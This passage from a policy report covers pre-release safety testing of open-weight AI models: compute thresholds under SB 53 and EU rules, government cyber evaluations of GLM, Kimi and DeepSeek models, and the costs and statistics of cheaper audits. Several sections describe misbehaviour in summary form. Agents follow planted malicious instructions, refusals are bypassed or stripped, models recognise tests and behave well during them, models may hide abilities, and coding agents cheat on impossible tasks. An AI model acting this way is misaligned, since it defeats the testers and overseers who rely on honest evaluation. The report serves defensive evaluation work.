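SB 53 makes no exception for open release, so a large frontier developer that publishes its weights must write a framework and report on each new frontier model, as a closed developer must. The law mentions the open-source community mainly as a source of advice. According to Goodwin (2025), the Department of Technology must consider the community's views when recommending changes to the definitions.

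California's law places its heavier duties on few open-weight developers, because those duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach about $840 million in 2028, and the company could become a large frontier developer at the start of 2029. California would then still have to enforce its law against a company in Beijing. An American company as large as Meta already far exceeds the revenue threshold, but it has the heavier duties only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

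### Compute estimates for open models

Open-weight developers often publish the two numbers that the 6ND formula needs. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, reported that Kimi K2, its leading model of 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

> 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 2.98 × 10^24

GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, used 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is about two-thirds of the EU's 10^25 threshold and 7 percent of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, took far more compute because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

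| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Training compute | Chip rental at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | $42 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $3.3 million |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | $7.7 million |

Only the oldest of these models is above the EU threshold. But the estimates cover only the main training run, and the Commission also counts reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. If Z.ai had generated about 10 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and trained on them once, GLM-5 would have crossed the threshold. The published figures do not show whether it did.

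Newer models are harder to classify. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, with the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its total size as about 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). If K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as K2, about 90 billion, it would cross the EU line at 18.5 trillion training tokens, only a fifth more than K2 had. It would need about 185 trillion to reach California's line of 10^26. K3 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model under EU rules but may well not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

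### What government testers found

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered three from DeepSeek. Agents built on one of them, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. *Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, also reports this finding. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The first weakness mainly endangers people who use the model as an agent, while the second matters more for deliberate misuse.

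Later that year the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. It was more capable than earlier open-weight models, but according to NIST it still trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agent tasks in hacking and software engineering. In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. It also did worse than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

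The July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 has the most detailed scores. ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web pages and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

| Cyber test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
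|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks in ten tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. The difference probably comes from how the testers worded the tasks, since much of an attacker's work looks like ordinary security research. A test that uses only openly malicious requests would make the model seem safer than it is.

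Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee says stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, and it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. It found that they performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The current gap may be slightly smaller than measured, because AISI did no special elicitation for the open models.

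The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

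On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A tester who made only five attempts could easily have missed that success. The exercise has no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected networks.

K3 also topped a popular web-programming leaderboard within a day of its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Its hacking results were much weaker, which shows that a model's best-known benchmark score can be a poor guide to its dangers.

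### GLM-5.3 and the developers' own tests

Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. But two months later, the company warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of tests and security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published scores on ExploitBench and another cyber benchmark, and worked with selected security partners during the delay.

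Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the screening and monitoring. A more relevant test for an open release measures what the model can do after an attacker has changed it. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, and reported that the result was still less capable than its closed model o3.

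Outside tests of GLM-5.3 mostly came too late to affect its release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the two-week delay was due to end, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, but testers with less at stake also found that the model had strong abilities.

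In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

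Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to reinforcement learning and other training after the main training run. Within about two months, those gains had made the tests of GLM-5.2 a poor guide to what people could download, even though the base model had not changed. A law that required testing only after a new main training run would not have required tests of GLM-5.3.

### American companies and Chinese weights

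The House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and published their report in November 2026. They looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS.

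DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A minimal safety test would cost $10,600, more than twice that minimum. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

Because Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with the Chinese developers, they have little leverage to demand test results. A regulator would also struggle to find these models through sales records. The committees point out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Fine-tuned derivatives are therefore even harder to trace than the originals.

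The report is better evidence of how widely these models are used than of the harm they do. Uses such as summarising support calls are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The committees also want the government to promote American alternatives, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. But their report shows that a testing duty on American developers would not cover models that American companies use every day.

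The committees also describe a more serious case in South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether they could have done the same without it.

### Should open release have a special rule?

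Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it in ways that a closed developer can refuse. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights, and governments, a nonprofit and a competitor have all tested Z.ai's models. But most of this scrutiny came after release, and researchers can do some of the work earlier, as the two institutes did with Kimi K3. The benefits of this scrutiny are a good reason to publish weights eventually, but they don't justify publishing them untested.

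Supporters also argue that open models increase competition. Businesses get capable models cheaply, and the developer can't withdraw the version they use. Z.ai says small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed companies would otherwise control. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios, as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. But attackers get the same tools, and the people they harm have no say in the release.

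A testing duty would reduce competition only if developers could not afford it. A thorough test would have added about 3 percent to the cost of renting chips for GLM-5, which is unlikely to stop a company like Z.ai. For a small academic model, though, the test could cost more than the training. It therefore makes sense to exempt small research models, but the exemption should depend on what the models can do, not on their licence.

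The main reason to test open-weight models before release is that release is irreversible. The strongest objection is that a test may change little, because a similar model will soon be available elsewhere, perhaps from a developer that ignores the testing rule. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months partly supports this objection, since keeping one model private would probably delay attackers by months rather than years. But defenders can use those months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were freely available.

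The reply also suggests that testers could save money by comparing a new open model with the best one that people can already download, and running the expensive tests only if the new model is clearly more dangerous. They would first need to give the new model good tools and remove its refusals, as an attacker would.

A staged release, in which the developer offers the model through an interface first and publishes the weights later, would allow time for testing before the weights are out. Moonshot and Z.ai both released models this way. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days and Z.ai planned two weeks. That is enough for a quick test, but the thorough test in the earlier budget takes six weeks. A law could require the longer wait only when the quick test gives worrying results.

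American and European lawmakers would still have trouble enforcing such a rule in China, but Beijing may impose its own. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. If the reviewers test for hacking and biological risks, their reviews could cover models that American and European rules miss. Foreign users would benefit most if the reviewers published their results.

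## Cheaper tests and what they miss

A thorough test takes six weeks and costs $231,000, which is too long for a two-week release window and too expensive for many small developers. Testers can cut the cost by asking fewer questions, testing in stages, retesting only what has changed, or having AI systems write and grade the tests. These methods are much cheaper, but they are better at comparing models than at finding rare or hidden dangers.

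### Fewer questions

Many benchmark questions are redundant. If nearly every model that answers one question correctly also answers another correctly, a tester can drop one of them and lose very little. Item response theory, a statistical method from school and university admission tests, helps testers find these overlaps. A common version, the two-parameter model, estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly as:

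> P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a × θ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 2, a model with an ability of 2 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 4 has an 88 percent chance.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version of this formula in four steps:

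1. Take many earlier models' answers to every question, and estimate a and b for each question.
2. Group the questions with similar values and keep one from each group.
3. Run the new model on those questions and estimate its ability.
4. Use the formula to predict how it would do on all the others.

Researchers estimated new models' full scores on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, to within 2 percentage points on average using 100 of its roughly 14,000 questions. Other researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

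Agent evaluations shrink much less, because they have fewer tasks and each task takes a long time to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, roughly a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. Even in the hardest comparison, with agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds, the shorter tests ranked 90 percent of pairs of agents correctly. But they predicted the agents' actual scores much less well, explaining 65 percent of the variation, down from 90 percent.

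A test can rank agents correctly even when its predicted scores are wrong. Suppose a new scaffold raises every agent's score by 15 points. The agents stay in the same order, but every prediction based on the old scaffold is 15 points too low. This error hardly matters to a customer choosing the best agent, but it could lead a safety tester to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold it has already crossed.

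Shorter tests are even worse at detecting rare dangers. The information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. A task with a 50 percent chance gives about 25 times as much information as one with a 1 percent chance, so a test shortened for efficiency drops the tasks that almost no model can solve. A new dangerous ability would often show up first in those tasks. If a test has 100 tasks, five of which no agent has ever solved, an agent that solves two of the five raises its score on the full test by only two points, and its score on the shortened test stays the same because those tasks were dropped.

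The method also assumes that a new model has the same pattern of strengths as earlier models. A model trained further on chemistry papers might answer hard chemistry questions but fail easy ones on other subjects, so its answers to 100 general questions would not reliably predict how well it does at chemistry.

Newer methods get more information from each run. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had an AI model summarise how each agent approached a task, then compared a new agent with earlier ones that had worked similarly. After one random task, their estimate of the agent's score on a 500-task programming benchmark was off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for item response theory alone. After 20 tasks, it was off by about 4. This is a much larger saving than 3.5-fold, but it relied on stored runs from 107 earlier systems,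 and testers of dangerous abilities rarely have such an archive.

Small developers are well placed to use such predictions, because a developer behind the frontier has many stronger models to compare its own with. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that a related method lost much more accuracy when researchers removed the strongest earlier models from the comparison than when they removed the weakest.

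Testers may do better to spend what they save on different scaffolds than on more tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that if testers kept using the same few scaffolds, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

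### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The costs below assume $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

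| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $552 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,520 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $55,200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $552,000 |

An upper bound of 1 percent on a model's failure rate is reassuring for common faults but almost useless for catastrophic ones, because a model failing at that rate would fail 10,000 times in a million similar requests. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 59 percent chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure.

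The bound is also too low when runs resemble each other. If a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's rough correction divides the 300 runs by 1.9. They then count as about 158, and the bound rises to 1.9 percent. A company can make a similar mistake by mixing up its units. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers could not work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

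The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. Attackers' requests may resemble the benchmark prompts more than ordinary users' requests do, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

Testers can learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording a single answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew. The paper extended that trend from 900 tested prompts to predict the risk from 90,000. In 86 percent of its misuse forecasts, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk. That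 is a wide margin, and the method assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model. The method is cheapest for developers who can see their model's output probabilities, as anyone with the weights can.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a red team's attacks succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence about a rare harm. The success rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a few days of expert work can be better value than thousands of automated runs.

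### Testing in stages

OpenAI already tests in stages. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated "scalable evaluations" for frequent use and expert-led "deep dives". The company can now improve a model without a major new training run, so it has to test more often.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, lets them skip thorough tests if a model meets three conditions. The model's general ability must be below a chosen level. The model must do much worse than human experts and an earlier generation of leading models on cheap tests of dangerous abilities. The developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

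When only the models flagged by a cheap test get a thorough one, the cost of testing depends on how many mistakes the cheap test makes. Suppose 100 models need testing, and 10 of them could cause serious harm. The cheap test flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless models. All 17 then get the thorough test, which we assume for simplicity makes no mistakes.

> Minimal tests: 100 × $10,600 = $1.06 million
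>
> Thorough tests: 17 × $231,000 = $3.93 million
>
> Total: $4.99 million

Thorough tests of all 100 would cost $23.1 million, so staging saves almost four fifths. But two dangerous models go on sale with a passing result. The tester can lower the score that triggers a thorough test, which catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones for thorough testing.

| Trigger for a thorough test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
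|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | $2.7 million | 5 |
| Medium score | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | $5.0 million | 2 |
| Low score | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | $9.4 million | 1 |
| Every model | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | $23.1 million | 0 |

Moving from the medium trigger to the low one costs another $4.4 million and finds one additional dangerous model. The extra spending is worthwhile if testing that model lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 1 in 230.

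The models missed by a screen based on general ability would probably be narrow specialists, such as a modest model trained heavily on virus research. METR's condition about training data is a sensible way to catch these, since it costs nothing to ask. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another precaution, setting the trigger well below the dangerous level so that a slight underestimate of a model's ability does no harm.

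A fixed trigger becomes less useful as models improve. METR's template gives the frontier of early 2024 as an example trigger, and many small developers' models in late 2026 are probably past that level. If the screen flagged 80 of the 100 models, the total would be $19.5 million and staging would save very little. A better trigger would compare each new model with the best freely available one that has already had a thorough test, and would be updated when testers have examined a stronger one.

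Testers could also add a middle stage before a laboratory trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which people without expert training plan a simulated attack over two days, some with the model's help only on the second day. Experts then score the plans. Two days of planning should cost far less than eight weeks in a laboratory, but a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

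### Retesting only what has changed

Many derivative models are based on a few originals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face, an average of about 675 per original. If a more capable model had as many, a thorough test of the original and a $500 retest of each derivative would cost about $570,000 in total. Testing every derivative separately would cost $7.2 million with a minimal test or $156 million with a thorough one.

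A retest could work as follows:

1. The original developer tests its model thoroughly and shares the questions, settings and results with modifiers.
2. The modifier runs the original and its own version on the same questions with the same settings.
3. It repeats some runs of each model to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. It adds new questions on the subject of its own training data.
5. If its version is clearly more dangerous, it pays for a fuller test, even if its changes are below the EU's one-third line.

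A test with 500 attack prompts can detect the average damage from ordinary fine-tuning. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covered five families of models and four everyday tasks, fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2 to 39.9 percent. On 500 prompts, that is a rise from about 161 successes to about 200, roughly two and a half times the usual random error. But a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent would mean about one success before fine-tuning and two or three after, a difference that could easily be chance.

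A developer that modifies a model has to test the exact version it releases. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A test of an earlier version may therefore be a poor guide to the released one, even if the developer used the same data for both.

Using training data to predict which derivatives need a retest is cheaper than retesting them all, but much less reliable. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asked leading AI models to predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. Given one model that misbehaved and one that did not, they would pick the misbehaving one 57 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using results from weaker models trained on the same data raised this to 72 to 76 percent. That is accurate enough to decide which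 derivatives to test first, but not to skip testing the others.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already allows something similar for the most capable models. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows, partly through benchmark results, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. Benchmark averages can stay the same while a rare danger appears, so a company should also have to show what it changed.

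### Tests that AI systems write and grade

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three AI models. An auditor invents a situation and plays the user and any software tools. The target, the model being tested, responds over many turns, and a judge scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or helping with a harmful request. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic transferred the tool to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Petri comes with over 170 ready-made scenarios, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

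Petri looks broadly for bad behaviour, while a companion tool measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used this tool to build test sets for four behaviours in a few days. They also labelled 40 conversations by hand to check the AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the second best had 0.75. These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the team had refined its instructions by studying those two judges' mistakes.

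In nine of ten cases, Bloom also distinguished normal models from ones with secret instructions to behave oddly. In the tenth, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. But the choice of auditor mattered a lot. For one odd behaviour, the gap between the altered and normal models was about six points on a ten-point scale with the best auditor and one point with GPT-5.

Small changes to the set-up can alter the scores just as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. One average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier tests. In general, most of the effect came from including a summary of the benchmark used in those tests. Giving the auditor a real codebase to work from lowered another score from 4.8 to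 1.3. The three AI judges agreed with each other only moderately.

A score of 3 from such a tool therefore means little by itself. Comparisons are more reliable if the tester keeps everything else the same. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran Petri and a simpler tool, Simula's *SimpleAudit*, on small local models and found that, with ten repeats, both tools reliably separated safe models from versions with their safeguards removed. *SimpleAudit* needs no paid connection to another company's model. This makes automated auditing well suited to a fine-tuning company that wants to compare its model before and after training.

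These tools mainly test behaviour. An AI judge can detect that a model gave instructions for growing a virus, but it may not be able to assess whether the instructions would work, so a developer still needs a biologist to check them.

### When a pass is wrong

A weak auditor can make a dangerous model look safe. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk with Petri and 82.1 with the researchers' own auditor, which they had specially trained and connected to real software agents. Giving Petri a stronger auditor model and the same tasks did not close the gap. The difference is large enough to take seriously, even though the researchers were promoting their own tool.

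A positive control can expose a weak test. The tester runs the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, such as a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the test does not find the ability there, a clean result on the new model is no evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability in them.

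Controls don't solve the problem of a model that recognises the test and behaves well during it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, these changes cut the rate of apparent test recognition by a median of 47.3 percent. The roughly half that remains is a serious weakness, and the measure counts only models that mention the test in their reasoning. The more realistic scenarios also hid some temptations so well that models failed to notice them, which lowered the scores without showing better behaviour.

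Small developers can make their audits more realistic by using their product's own instructions and tools. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor materials from real products. The tests' "realism win rate", which measures how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but most of the tests were still fairly easy to spot.

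Even an honest test can do harm if people read too much into a pass. A customer might take it as proof of safety, or a large laboratory might use it to avoid a thorough test. In the example with 100 models, the minimal test finds eight dangerous models that would otherwise have gone untested, but if it replaced thorough tests, two dangerous models would go undetected. It therefore makes sense to offer the cheap test only to developers that would otherwise not have to test. They should also publish the numbers of runs and failures instead of the word "passed". Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result with both figures.

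### A minimum test for a small developer

The test below combines these methods for a company that has its model's weights. It compares four models: the new one, a copy that the company has trained not to refuse, either the original model or the company's previous release, and a positive control. Token and staff prices are the same as in the earlier budgets.

| Part | What the developer does | Cost |
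|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 questions, one attempt, on all four models | $268 |
| Hacking | 70 tasks, one attempt of up to 2 million tokens, on all four models | $510 |
| Copy without refusals | Fine-tune the new model to answer every request | $470 |
| Automated audit | 300 different scenarios in the product's own setting, with $1.84 each for target, auditor and judge | $1,656 |
| Engineer | 80 hours at $100 to run the tests and read conversations | $8,000 |
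| Biologist | 16 hours at $150 to read answers and write questions on any new biological or chemical data | $2,400 |
| **Total** | | **about $13,300** |

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Before the audit starts, the developer has to write down what counts as a failure.

The model would need a thorough test if any of these were true:

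- The copy without refusals does about as well on virology or hacking as the best freely available model that has had a thorough test, or better.
- The developer trained the model specially on biological or chemical data, and the biologist finds that it has gained dangerous knowledge.
- The audit finds a severe failure that happens again when the developer repeats the scenario.

If the test did not find the known abilities of the positive control, the developer would have to fix the test and start again.

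This test can show that fine-tuning has badly weakened a model's refusals, or that its scores on dangerous subjects have jumped. If the model gets through 300 scenarios without a failure, the developer can also say that the failure rate in similar situations is probably below about 1 percent. This doesn't establish that the model is safe, because the test is too small to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs and doesn't measure whether the model helps a novice in a real laboratory. A model could also pass because it hides its abilities, or because it needs more than the limit of 2 million tokens for a difficult attack. Raising that limit to 50 million for the copy without refusals would cost only about $3,200.

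The test would cost $13,300, or 0.13 percent of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $10 million a year. For a company that spent $470 on fine-tuning, the test would cost 28 times as much as the training. If the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with biology, chemistry or hacking, the company could reasonably run only the comparison with the original model, as long as someone had already tested that model well.

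## Shared and publicly funded testing

Many small developers could pay $13,300 for a minimum test, but few could pay $231,000 for a thorough one, and hardly any could run their own laboratory trial. Taxpayers, donors or other developers could cover the rest of the cost. The arrangements below differ in who controls the tests and who learns the results.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who tests | Who sees the results | Where it breaks |
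|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free public tests | Whoever wrote them, then the developer for staff | The developer | The developer, unless it publishes | Questions leak, and staff still cost money |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | The government and the developer, sometimes the public | Small budgets, voluntary access, changes of policy |
| Public computing | Taxpayers | The developer or a researcher | Whoever runs the test | Most of the bill is for staff |
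| EU sandbox | Taxpayers, for small firms | The developer, under supervision | The developer and the authority | Built for products, with little for dangerous abilities |
| Hired outside evaluator | The developer | The evaluator | The developer, the government and, with redactions, the public | The evaluator wants to keep its client |
| Pooled fees | All developers, by revenue | A body that the pool funds | Whoever the rules name | The largest payers may leave or want control |

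### Free tests and free computing

A free test saves a developer the cost of writing questions, which was about $400,000 for the virology test. It does not cover the cost of having people run the test and read the answers. Staff time accounts for $10,400 of the $13,300 cost of the test for a small developer.

Published questions also lose their value once developers train on them, whether deliberately or by accident. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco wrote a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. A startup could hardly afford to do the same. A public body could keep one set of questions secret and use it to test any model a developer submits, but it would need its own staff and computers.

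California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support AI research and safety testing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, but only "upon appropriation", so the legislature has to approve the money separately. The consortium would first produce a framework, due by 1 January 2027, and the cluster itself would come later. If the University of California hosts CalCompute, it may accept private donations, so some of the money could come from AI companies. The membership rules reserve consortium seats for academics, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts, but none for small AI developers.

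Free computing would cut the cost of a thorough test only from $231,000 to about $176,000, and that of the small developer's test from $13,300 to $10,400. The law also requires the CalCompute cluster to have staff who support and train its users. If they included a few experienced evaluators, they could save a small developer more than the free computing would.

### Government institutes

When a government institute tests a model, the public pays and the developer mainly supplies access. The budgets have been modest. Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the American centre in 2024, while Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives about £66 million a year. The $10 million would buy 43 thorough tests at $231,000 each if the centre spent it on nothing else. Just $1 million would buy 75 of the $13,300 tests, which suggests that a government could check many small developers' models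 quite cheaply.

The institutes' published evaluations mostly cover models from the largest laboratories and the best-known open-weight models, which is a sensible use of limited staff. The institutes could test a small company's open-weight model without the company's consent, as CAISI did with Chinese models, but to test a closed model they would need the company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

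The developer often controls how much the public learns about test results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes and several private evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". A small firm might welcome this discretion, because publishing a bad result could end its business, but its customers would then have to rely on the firm's own account of the result.

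Government testing also depends on politics, as the American centre's reorganisation and the dispute over Britain's access showed. A startup that plans its releases around free government tests could lose those tests after an election.

### EU sandboxes and testing facilities

The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tries out an AI system under an authority's supervision. This is valuable to startups that are unsure whether their product is legal. Small and medium-sized companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. Authorities do not fine participants who follow their guidance in good faith, but participants remain liable for any damage they cause.

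A sandbox is less useful for finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because it provides legal guidance and supervision, and the authority running it may employ no virologists or security researchers. Since 2023, the EU and its member states have also funded four networks of testing facilities, for health care, food and farming, manufacturing, and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million. A company can try a robot in a realistic factory there, but the facilities do not specialise in catastrophic misuse. Adding tests for such misuse to the health network might be cheaper than starting a new institute, because the network already has laboratories and staff.

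### One tester and many models

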